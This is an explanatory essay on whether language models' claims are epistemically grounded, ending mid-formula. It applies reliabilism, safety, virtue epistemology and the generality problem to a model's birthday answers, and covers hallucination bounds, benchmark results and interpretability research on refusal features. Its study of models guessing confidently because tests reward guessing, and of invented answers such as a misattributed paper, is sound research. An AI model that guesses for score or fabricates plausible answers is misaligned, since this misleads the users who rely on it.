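# Epistemic grounding and whether a language model's assertions answer to evidence

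## Knowledge, assertion and how a language model produces a claim

Epistemic grounding is the connection between a claim and whatever would make it known or justified. The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" is true whether it comes from a geography teacher, a parrot or a large language model (a computer system that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text). Most people would say that only the teacher knows it. She learned it from books and maps, could tell a doubtful pupil where to look it up, and would stop saying it if France moved its capital to Lyon, whereas the parrot would keep repeating it. It is much less clear how to classify the model, and what it would need for its sentence to count as knowledge or as a genuine assertion.

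Knowledge and assertion do not always go together. A shy pupil may know the capital of France and never say so, while a liar asserts things he knows to be false. Knowing is a relation to a fact, whereas asserting is an act in which a speaker puts a sentence forward as true and gives other people the right to rely on it. The idea of answering to evidence is useful for both. A claim answers to evidence when evidence for or against it would affect whether the speaker makes it. A teacher's claim meets this condition, unlike a parrot's. Whether a language model's claim does depends on which evidence is meant and when it arrives, so answering the question requires some knowledge of how these systems work.

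### Justified true belief and Gettier's objection

On the traditional analysis, a person knows that something is so when she believes it, it is true, and she has a justification for believing it. The truth condition means that nobody can know that Lyon is the capital of France, because Paris is. The belief condition excludes someone who reads the right answer off a card without accepting it, and the justification condition excludes someone who accepts it on a lucky guess. A parrot that utters a true sentence neither believes it nor has a justification for it.

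Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can meet even the belief condition for knowledge. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys their positions. Some consider talk of a model's beliefs a category mistake, or at best a convenient fiction. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models plainly answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein take an intermediate position. They find good evidence that models have internal states that represent the world, but they doubt that outputs which shift with the wording of a prompt can express anything as stable as a belief.

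A justified true belief may not be knowledge, as the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed in a 1963 paper. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he unknowingly has ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was true and he had good reasons for it, but he did not know it, because his reasons were about Jones's prospects and coins, while the facts that made it true were about his own.

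Something similar could happen in a language model. Suppose a user asks for the surname of a small town's mayor, and the model's answer derives from text about a different town of the same name, whose mayor happens to share the surname. The answer is correct, so checking it would reveal no fault. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that a high test score is only defeasible evidence that a model has the ability the test is supposed to measure, since the test questions may have appeared in the training text, or a superficial regularity may happen to lead to the right answers.

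### Three families of account

Gettier's paper set off a long search for what else knowledge requires. Reliabilists look to how a belief was formed. On the best-known version, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the kind of process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe or defend that process. Of the theories of knowledge, reliabilism is the easiest to apply to machines, since a system that gets capital cities right almost every time has at least a prima facie claim to reliability about them. How strong that claim is depends largely on how one defines "the process".

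On reasons-based accounts, knowing that Paris is the capital of France also requires believing it for good reasons, which on many versions the person must be able to give when asked. Having good reasons is not enough if the belief rests on something else. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons it rests on the basing relation. A perfect score on a geography quiz would therefore show little about whether a model knows the answers. A defender of these accounts would look for something inside the model that functions as a reason, and for evidence that the output depends on it.

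The third family starts from speech and treats assertion as an activity with rules. The central rule specifies what standing a speaker must have towards a claim to assert it properly, and on one prominent view she must know it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) draws on the British philosopher Michael Dummett, for whom the function of the concept of truth is to regulate the game of assertion. False assertions are open to criticism, and a competent speaker will normally avoid uttering a sentence she judges false. The paper argues that anyone who has mastered the concept of truth knows how to regulate assertions in this way, that present-day models cannot do so, and that they therefore lack the concept. As the paper acknowledges, inability does not by itself show a lack of know-how, since circumstances can prevent a person from doing something she knows how to do. The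 premise about present-day models is also empirical and could become outdated.

Better engineering is less likely to answer Robert Brandom's version of the objection. Brandom, an American philosopher, describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. A player who asserts something takes on a commitment, and the other players keep score of who is committed to what and whether they are entitled to it. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), the outputs of language models enter into this practice because people assess them, but the models do not keep score themselves. Even a system that named every capital city correctly would not be a player in Brandom's sense if it took no part in holding anyone to their commitments.

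These families of theories can disagree about a single output. A reliabilist might grant that a model with an excellent record on capitals knows that Paris is the capital of France. A philosopher who requires reasons could withhold judgement despite that record, and a follower of Brandom could deny that the model had asserted anything.

### Reference and the senses of "grounding"

Whether a language model has grounds for its claims is a separate question from whether its words refer to anything. Suppose a tourist says, for fun, that the number of trees in Paris today is even. "Paris" refers to the city, and his sentence is either true or false. It has about a one in two chance of being true, but he has no grounds for it.

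Reference requires much less than knowledge on the causal theory of names. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam held that a word refers through a causal chain that runs from its present use back through earlier speakers to an original naming. Kripke observed that speakers successfully refer to people about whom they know almost nothing, or about whom most of their beliefs are false. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, whose argument Millière and Buckner report, extend the theory to language models, arguing that a model's words could refer if the model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right chains. Perhaps a model's words do refer, but that would not be evidence of knowledge, because the theory allows ignorant and mistaken speakers to refer too. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, similarly argues that a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable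 claims, and he moves the discussion from reference to assertion, commitment and accountability.

Researchers have blurred the distinction by using the word "grounding" for several things. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023; final version 2026) distinguishes five kinds. Referential grounding connects a representation with something in the world, as the word "Paris" connects with the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects a representation with sensory and motor representations, as the concept of football connects with representations of kicking a ball and seeing a pitch. Relational grounding links words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male". Communicative grounding is the work speakers do to establish that they have understood one another. Epistemic grounding links linguistic expressions to information in a knowledge base.

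Coelho Mollo and Millière use "epistemic grounding" to mean that a system draws on a store of information. Their example is MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that suggested diagnoses by searching a store of rules and facts about blood infections. A language model can have epistemic grounding in this sense if engineers connect it to an external database, or possibly because its training has left so much information inside it that it works like a knowledge base. The trade publisher TDWI defines grounding differently. In its *Grounding AI Outputs to Verifiable Reality* (2026), an output is grounded if a reader can trace it to a source or otherwise anchor it outside the model's own memory. "The capital of France is Paris", produced from that memory alone, would therefore be ungrounded however reliable the model was on the subject.

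Neither usage captures what epistemologists are after. A database may be out of date, a system may answer without drawing on the database it can access, and the geography teacher has no database at all. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses the phrase more broadly. Following Brandom, it asks whether a text makes a claim more strongly than the entitlement behind it allows, as when someone writes that an effect is large and the evidence settled when the findings support much less. The wide sense of epistemic grounding, with which this section began, covers all of these cases because it includes anything that could make a claim known or justified, such as a link to a store of information.

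Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can be about the world if the states carry information about it through some causal route, however indirect, and training selected them because they carry that information. They think training for factual accuracy can do this selecting. They do not offer the theory as an account of knowledge, and they think having such states is unlikely to suffice for it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects even the claim that the states are about the world, because the selection gets its connection with the world from the human raters who judge the answers. This is contestable as an objection about meaning, since people also get much of their contact with the world from others. For epistemic purposes, it raises the more practical question of how much the raters knew and whether they checked.

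### From training text to a printed sentence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model itself is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

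P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

When a language model computes a prediction, an operation called attention lets it weigh the other tokens in the sequence, so "France" at the start of a sentence can affect what it predicts many words later.

The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses text from websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words. At each position in the text, the training program compares the network's prediction with the token that actually came next. The usual penalty, or loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9, it is 0.11. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and the program moves on to the next piece of text.

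The pretraining loss depends on the words in the text, so the network learns "Paris" as the capital of France because people wrote "Paris", and they wrote it mostly because it is true. If people had written "Lyon" in every atlas and encyclopaedia, the network would have learned "Lyon" just as efficiently. Any connection pretraining gives a model to the facts therefore depends on the people who wrote the text.

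Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model can only repeat likely words because it was trained to predict them. They argue that this mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to flip a square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. By learning to predict the transcripts, the network had come to track the board itself. However, Othello is a closed world with strict rules, and later analysis suggests that the network relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. Whether models trained on ordinary text track the real world in a similar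 way is more controversial.

A network that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may well respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions. To make it useful to people, developers first train it further on selected examples of prompts and good responses. Then people rank alternative responses, and typically a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences by assigning each response a score *r*. A common formula sets the probability that raters prefer response A to response B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Further training adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Accuracy improves a score to the extent that raters recognise it, so a fluent mistake that they miss scores as well as a fluent, accurate answer.

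For some tasks, developers can reward a model's answers without relying on human opinion. A program can compare the solution of a mathematical problem with a known answer, or run code against a set of tests, and give a reward only if the result is right, so correctness enters the training signal directly. Developers often use such rewards to train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, a stage of training that Millière and Buckner describe as standard for the most advanced systems. This works where a machine can check the result, which is much easier for a date or a capital city than for the fairness of a verdict on Napoleon.

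All of this normally happens before a user types anything, and the weights stay fixed during the conversation. To produce an answer, the software computes a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Picking the token is called sampling and usually involves chance. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much chance is involved. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the only possible continuations are "Paris" at 0.9 and "Lyon" at 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "Paris" rises to about 0.99, and at a temperature of 2 it drops to 0.75. The same model can therefore give the right answer one time and a wrong one the next, even though nothing it has learned has changed. The probabilities also apply to tokens,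 not claims. "The capital of France is" might continue with "Paris", but also with "a" or "located", so a low probability for "Paris" at that point need not reflect uncertainty about geography.

The model can take into account only what fits into its context window at one time, a limited span of tokens that holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the answer as it grows. Information can reach an answer through the model's weights or through this window. An answer that draws on the weights alone, without documents or tools, is a closed-book answer. News that breaks after training cannot affect a closed-book answer, but if a user pastes a news report into the window, the model's probabilities may shift immediately.

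Retrieval uses this second route. Software turns the user's question into a search, finds passages that seem relevant, and places them in the context window before the model answers. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, as before. The passages influence the probabilities, but so do the weights. The answer may follow the passages, the weights, or a mixture of the two, and a reader often can't tell which from the wording alone.

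A tool call works similarly, except that the model's own output triggers it. The model generates text in an agreed format that names a program, such as a calculator, search engine or database, and supplies an input for it. The surrounding software recognises the format, interrupts generation, runs the program and inserts the result into the context window, and the model continues. If the question is how many days have passed since the storming of the Bastille, a calendar program can calculate the number, and the model only has to request it and copy it correctly.

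This makes it harder to say whose claim the final sentence is. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) ask whether representational content in systems with retrieval, memory and tools belongs to the underlying model, the temporary state of the whole system, some planning component, or a loop of tool use over time. The same uncertainty affects knowledge. A reliabilist assessing the answer about the Bastille must first decide whether the process that produced it is the model alone, which might do the sum badly, or the model together with the calendar program.

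## Whether a model knows a stranger's birthday

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three dates were wrong. AI researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

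A correct answer is a more instructive case than a wrong one, because no theory counts a wrong answer as knowledge. Suppose a retired surveyor called Marta Ellwood was born on 9 May, and hardly anyone has written about her. A user asks a model for her birthday, with search turned off, and it outputs "9 May". The same model correctly gives Albert Einstein's birthday as 14 March. Most people would be inclined to say that the model knows Einstein's birthday, if it knows anything, and that it got Ellwood's right by luck. Theories of knowledge explain this difference in several ways, and those explanations give different results when applied to how a model arrives at a date.

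### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing to pretraining. They show that a model that would do badly at telling true statements from false ones must also do badly at producing true statements.

Plausible statements of a given type, such as "Ellwood's birthday is 9 May", can be divided into a set V of valid ones and a much larger set E of errors. For a birthday, there is one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to statements in E. A second measure, err_quiz, comes from a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are random picks from E. An item is classified as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, and err_quiz is the share of items classified wrongly.

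Each kind of quiz mistake has a price in generation. Suppose the model marks a tenth of the errors as valid. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they take up more than a tenth of the model's output. The other kind of mistake is a valid statement that falls below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, in the sense that statements above the threshold get the same total probability from the model as they have in the training text, the probability missing from those valid statements must lie on other statements below the threshold. Valid ones can absorb only a little of it, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest falls on errors. Adding up the two kinds gives

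err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the departure from calibration. If nothing in the text helps to tell right birthdays from wrong ones, the model can do no better on the quiz than a coin, so err_quiz is one half and the error rate is close to 100%.

In practice the text contains some birthdays and not others. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing, who worked out how to judge the probability of meeting something new from the number of things met exactly once. If 200 out of 1,000 birthday statements in a text concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it, the next statement has a chance of about 20% of concerning someone new. With *s* for the share of training examples that are the only one to give a particular person's birthday, and *N* for the number of examples, the theorem for birthdays is

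err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and δ is zero, the model gets at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong. The same theorem shows that a calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20%, so in this setting the bound is nearly tight. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

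In the theorem, *s* only estimates how many people the text leaves out. The unavoidable errors concern those people, so the theorem does not say that models forget what they have seen once. A real network may also lose facts that were in its text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training the open model OLMo and inserted invented passages, including some about a government of Mars. The probability the model gave to the invented details jumped as soon as it had trained on a passage, then declined as training continued on other text.

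The theorem assumes that each person has one correct birthday, drawn at random and independently of everyone else's, so a girl called Noelle is no more likely than anyone else to have been born at Christmas. It also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. In reality, reference books for decades gave Louis Armstrong's birthday as 4 July 1900, the date he gave himself, but a baptismal record shows 4 August 1901. Finally, the theorem assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way and that users' questions have the same distribution as those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect relaxing the last three assumptions to raise the error rate.

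A model can, however, escape the bound by giving up calibration. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines the rest. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because it would rescale the model's probabilities if that lowered the loss, but later training need not keep δ there. The bound therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that finished products still guess because tests reward guessing.

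### Process reliabilism

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out process reliabilism in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). He observed that beliefs from guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation seem unjustified, while beliefs from perception, memory and careful reasoning seem justified. His explanation was that the first group often produces false beliefs and the second mostly produces true ones. He left vague how reliable a process must be, but he did not require perfection.

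Some processes, such as memory, work on beliefs a person already has, and Goldman did not count them as unreliable just because those beliefs were false. He called such a process conditionally reliable if it yields true beliefs when it starts from true ones. Pretraining resembles memory in this way, because it passes on a text's errors, such as Armstrong's false date, along with its truths.

Suppose that a model's answer expresses a belief or something close to one. Reliabilism then implies that the answer about Einstein is justified, since models seldom err on facts that their training text repeats often. The answer about Ellwood is not justified, because picking dates for people absent from the text succeeds only about one time in 365, and one correct answer does not change that rate. These verdicts match common sense, but only because the process behind the second answer was described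 as "picking dates for people absent from the text".

### Sensitivity and safety

Other philosophers replaced the success rate with a test of what the person would have believed had things been different. Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), held that if a person knows something by a certain method, she would not have believed it by that method had it been false, a condition known as sensitivity. He added a fourth condition, adherence, which requires that if the thing were true and she used the method, she would believe it.

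The model's answer about Einstein is sensitive to the truth, because if he had been born on 15 March, the biographies would have given that date and so would the model. Its answer about Ellwood is insensitive, because the training text would have been the same if Ellwood had been born on 10 May, and the model might still have produced 9 May.

Suppose instead that the training text did contain one obituary of Ellwood, which gave her birthday as 9 May, and that it left a faint trace, so that the network assigns 9 May a probability of 30% and spreads the other 70% evenly over the remaining dates. If she had been born on 10 May, the obituary would have given that date, and the 30% would have gone to it. The model would then have output 9 May only about once in 500 attempts, so its answer passes the sensitivity test almost perfectly. But it fails the adherence test, because with her birthday as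 it is, the model produces the true date only 30% of the time.

Under the sensitivity condition, the model cannot know that the records of Einstein's birth are genuine, because it would still output that they were if they had all been forged. Nozick would therefore have to allow that the model knows Einstein's birthday without knowing that the records are not forged. He accepted consequences of this sort, but many philosophers regard them as a reason to drop the condition.

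Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson proposed a safety condition instead. In Sosa's formulation (1999), a belief is safe if the person would hold it only if it were true. Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. A traveller who reads the time from a working clock has a safe belief about the time, but one who happens to glance at a stopped clock at the right moment does not.

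Some of the similar cases are easy to produce for a model, because one can ask the same question again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai, and had one of them been right, the other two would have shown that it could easily have been wrong. Einstein's date would come out the same every time. The Ellwood of the obituary is harder to classify, because the result depends on the sampling temperature. If the whole date is treated as one token, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of 9 May from 30% to over 98%. The weights and the trace of the obituary are the same, but the answer is unsafe at one setting and fairly safe at the other. Anyone who applies safety to language models therefore has to assess the network together with the software around it.

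Repeating the question is a limited test of knowledge. At a very low temperature, a model with no information about Ellwood may answer 9 May every time, because it gives that date a slightly higher probability than any other. If that answer happens to be right, it looks safe on Sosa's formulation, since the model would always give it and her birthday is fixed. Williamson's appeal to similar cases gives a better result if those cases include other people like Ellwood, because always choosing the most probable date would give the wrong answer for nearly all of them.

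### Success through competence

Sosa later changed his approach. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) he compared a belief to an archer's shot, which can be accurate (it hits the target), adroit (it shows skill), and apt (it hits the target because of the skill). If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge", and says that "reflective knowledge" also requires a competent grasp of one's own reliability.

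A model's answer about Einstein is apt if it is right because the model can reproduce facts that appear often in its training text. The lucky answer about Ellwood also shows some competence, since the model recognised a request for a birthday, replied in the right format, and chose a date that exists. However, it would have shown the same abilities if it had answered 10 May instead, so they don't explain why it was right.

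Sosa distinguishes the seat of a competence from the shape and situation a person must be in to exercise it. A driver who is asleep or on ice still has her ability to drive but cannot use it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models, testing separately whether a fact is stored in a model's weights and whether the model can produce it on request. It measures storage by supplying up to the full context in which the fact originally appeared, and recall by direct closed-book questions, which it also poses as multiple choice. It also varies the direction of the question, since a model may be able to go from a person to a date but not from the date to the person. The paper argues that recall is the bottleneck. If so, many failures are closer to those of a driver on ice than to those of someone who never learned to drive, and a failed answer is weaker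 evidence of missing competence than it appears.

It is debatable whether a model has competences in Sosa's sense. Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries, and a critic could deny that a model tries to get a birthday right. A defender can reply that Sosa meant animal knowledge to be undemanding, and that training a model to answer correctly gives it something to succeed or fail at.

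### The generality problem

Every belief-forming process belongs to many types, and the types can differ in reliability. Goldman noticed this difficulty in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made it their central objection in "The Generality Problem for Reliabilism" (1998). Someone who sees a maple tree through a window at noon is using vision, vision through glass, and a process of identifying trees by their leaves. Reliabilism doesn't determine whether the resulting belief is justified until someone specifies which of these types counts.

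Suppose a user asks a language model 1,000 birthday questions, 900 about people who appear often in its training text and 100 about people who rarely do.

| Description of the process | Questions | Right answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a birthday question | 1,000 | 892 | 89.2% |
| Answering about a common name | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Answering about a rare name | 100 | 10 | 10% |

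If justification requires 85% reliability, the broad description makes the answer about Ellwood justified, although nine in ten answers about people like her are false. If it requires 95%, the same description leaves even the answer about Einstein unjustified. The broad figure also depends on the mix of questions. With 500 questions of each type, it would fall to 54% without any change in the model. A narrower description does not solve the problem either. The narrowest process is the production of this one answer, which has a reliability of 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong, so a lucky guess would always be justified.

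Goldman replied in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) by choosing the narrowest type of process that is causally operative in producing the belief. Identifying that type in a model is partly an empirical matter. If a network retrieves Einstein's birthday with one mechanism and makes up Ellwood's with another, there are two processes, with reliabilities of 98% and 10%. If it runs one mechanism that works better on stronger traces, as the gradual gains and losses found by Chang and colleagues might suggest, Goldman's rule could lead back to the combined figure of 89.2%.

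James Beebe (2004) proposed dividing a process until no further factor makes a statistical difference to its success. This rules out the 89.2% figure, since success depends on how often a name appears in the training text. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson replied in 2013 that the dividing need never stop before it reaches single cases, which brings back the 100% and the 0%. One could limit the division to factors that there is independent reason to think relevant. For birthdays, exposure in the training text is such a factor, since it matters both in theory and in measurements. But the user usually can't see how often a name appeared in that text.

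Mark Heller (1995) thought that reliabilists should not look for a single answer, since the standards for "reliable" vary with the conversation. A quizmaster who asks only about celebrities can rightly call the process reliable, while a genealogist who researches forgotten surveyors can rightly deny it. This matches how people choose tools, but it makes whether the model's belief is justified depend on who is discussing it. Juan Comesaña (2006) instead defined the type of process by the evidence on which a belief is based. That works well for a detective, but it is hard to apply to a closed-book answer because it is unclear what the evidence is. The user's question contains Ellwood's name and nothing about her date of birth.

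Defenders of reliabilism also point out that its rivals have the same problem. Safety requires deciding which cases are similar, and the verdict above changed depending on whether those were other attempts at Ellwood's birthday or attempts at other obscure people's birthdays. Sosa needs to say whether the relevant competence is at birthdays in general or at famous people's birthdays. Michael Bishop argued in 2010 that everyone faces the problem, because any plausible theory must at some point let a person's justification depend on a reliable way of reasoning. His argument removes a reason to prefer the rivals, but it doesn't help anyone choose a row of the table. For deciding whether to trust an answer, the sensible choice is the narrowest group with a known difference in accuracy, which for Ellwood means the 10%.

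### Closed-book accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Actual test scores raise the same difficulty. SimpleQA Verified, which Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google built from an earlier OpenAI test, has 1,000 short factual questions with a cleaned-up answer key. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test independently, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that 22% of the answers are dates. When the test launched in September 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 55.6, which averages the share of all questions it answered correctly and the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that simple accuracy rose from 54.5% for that model to 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, within a few months.

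How often a model declines to answer depends on the instructions as well as on the model. Epoch AI found that, given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a request for a single best guess, and the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1% among the models it tested again. A score obtained this way describes how a model guesses on demand, not how it answers a user who leaves it free to decline.

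*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, leaves that freedom in place. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, which a program wrote from authoritative sources. To answer one of them, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models get no tools and are told to answer only if confident. The main score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions, so a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores zero. In November 2025 the best score was 4.8, and the highest accuracy was 39%.

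Scores have improved a great deal since. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions that had become too easy, with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a score of 46. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1 must get about 22% of the questions wrong and decline or give a partly correct answer on only about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's listed hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all those that are not fully correct, is 11%. Together with its score, this implies that it answers roughly 59% of the questions correctly and under 5% wrongly.

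Fable 5.1 is ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon in reliability by 68% to 59% when all questions are counted, but Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead by about 93% to 76% when only clearly right or wrong answers are counted. A reliabilist who asks whether a particular answer is justified should prefer the second count, because there is no belief to assess when a model gives no answer.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show the same trade-off. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of the company's own set of hard questions correctly without search and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 did.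 It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the error bars.

The designers chose questions that models tended to get wrong, so these percentages are presumably lower than the rates on everyday questions. Even the 2,104 closed-book questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which reflect what users want to know and have answers in Wikipedia, include only ones that a group of open models found hard. For obscure facts, a single answer key may be too simple. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests little-known facts for which there are several verified accounts, as there might be if Ellwood's gravestone and birth certificate disagreed. It counts recall as complete only if the model gives all the accounts and nothing false.

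None of these tests includes private people's birthdays. AA-Omniscience covers professional subjects, and SimpleQA Verified covers facts that somebody thought worth recording, in areas such as politics, art and sport. Judging how far to trust "9 May" would require the success rate for people as obscure as Ellwood. A score of 68% or 93% on other questions is a poor substitute.

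## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

"I don't know" would have been a better answer for the user who asked for Marta Ellwood's birthday, and models do sometimes decline like this. Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of such a sports figure.

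A model that could reliably distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't would have something like the grasp of its own reliability that Sosa requires for reflective knowledge. Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku has this grasp depends on what in the network causes the two replies to differ.

### Familiar names and a default to decline

A network processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers. Such a list means little to a human reader, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild it from a few entries in a very large dictionary:

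x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list, b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of numbers called a feature, and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. For any one token, most of the a's are zero, so researchers can often work out what a feature stands for from the texts in which it is active. They can also steer a model by adding a multiple of one feature to x while the model runs. If this changes the output, the feature influences the model's behaviour and does not merely accompany it.

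In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method to look for features that distinguish known names from unknown ones. They asked two open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. A few features, mostly in the middle layers, were active almost exclusively on one group or the other, whether the name was of a player, film, city or song. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

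Ferrando and colleagues then put 100 questions about unknown names to Google's chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though it led the model to invent an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found the features in the base model, before any chat training, so the model seems to learn to recognize names in pretraining and to use that recognition for refusals after later training.

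Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote a "can't answer" reply seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the default features, and the model answers. The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the known-answer features, so the "can't answer" features stay active. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

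The researchers acknowledge that this is only part of the mechanism. They had to push features far beyond their ordinary levels to get these effects, and strengthening the unknown-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline.

The same mechanism can lead to invented answers. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-name features, though more weakly than Jordan's, and these had suppressed the default. When the researchers inhibited the features strongly enough, the model declined. The name was familiar enough to trigger an answer, but the model apparently had no paper to go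 with it and produced a plausible one.

### Calibration and the threshold rule

A model may have partial information about a name, like the faint trace of Ellwood's obituary, so sorting names into known and unknown is not enough. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, is a useful measure of confidence. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, stating 90% confidence in half of them and 60% in the rest. It is calibrated if 90 of the first hundred and 60 of the second are right. If only 75 and 45 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points in each group. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, here 15 points.

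The theorem about rare facts uses a different sense of calibration, which compares a model's probabilities with those in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated in that sense, because it should decline to answer where the text would have given a date.

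Good calibration does not guarantee that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that assigns 75% confidence to each of 200 answers and gets 150 right is perfectly calibrated on them, but a user cannot use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

Most tests do not reward a model for making that distinction. Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a blind guess at Ellwood's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the finished model can end up guessing when it does not know.

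The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question itself. A right answer earns one point, declining earns none, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

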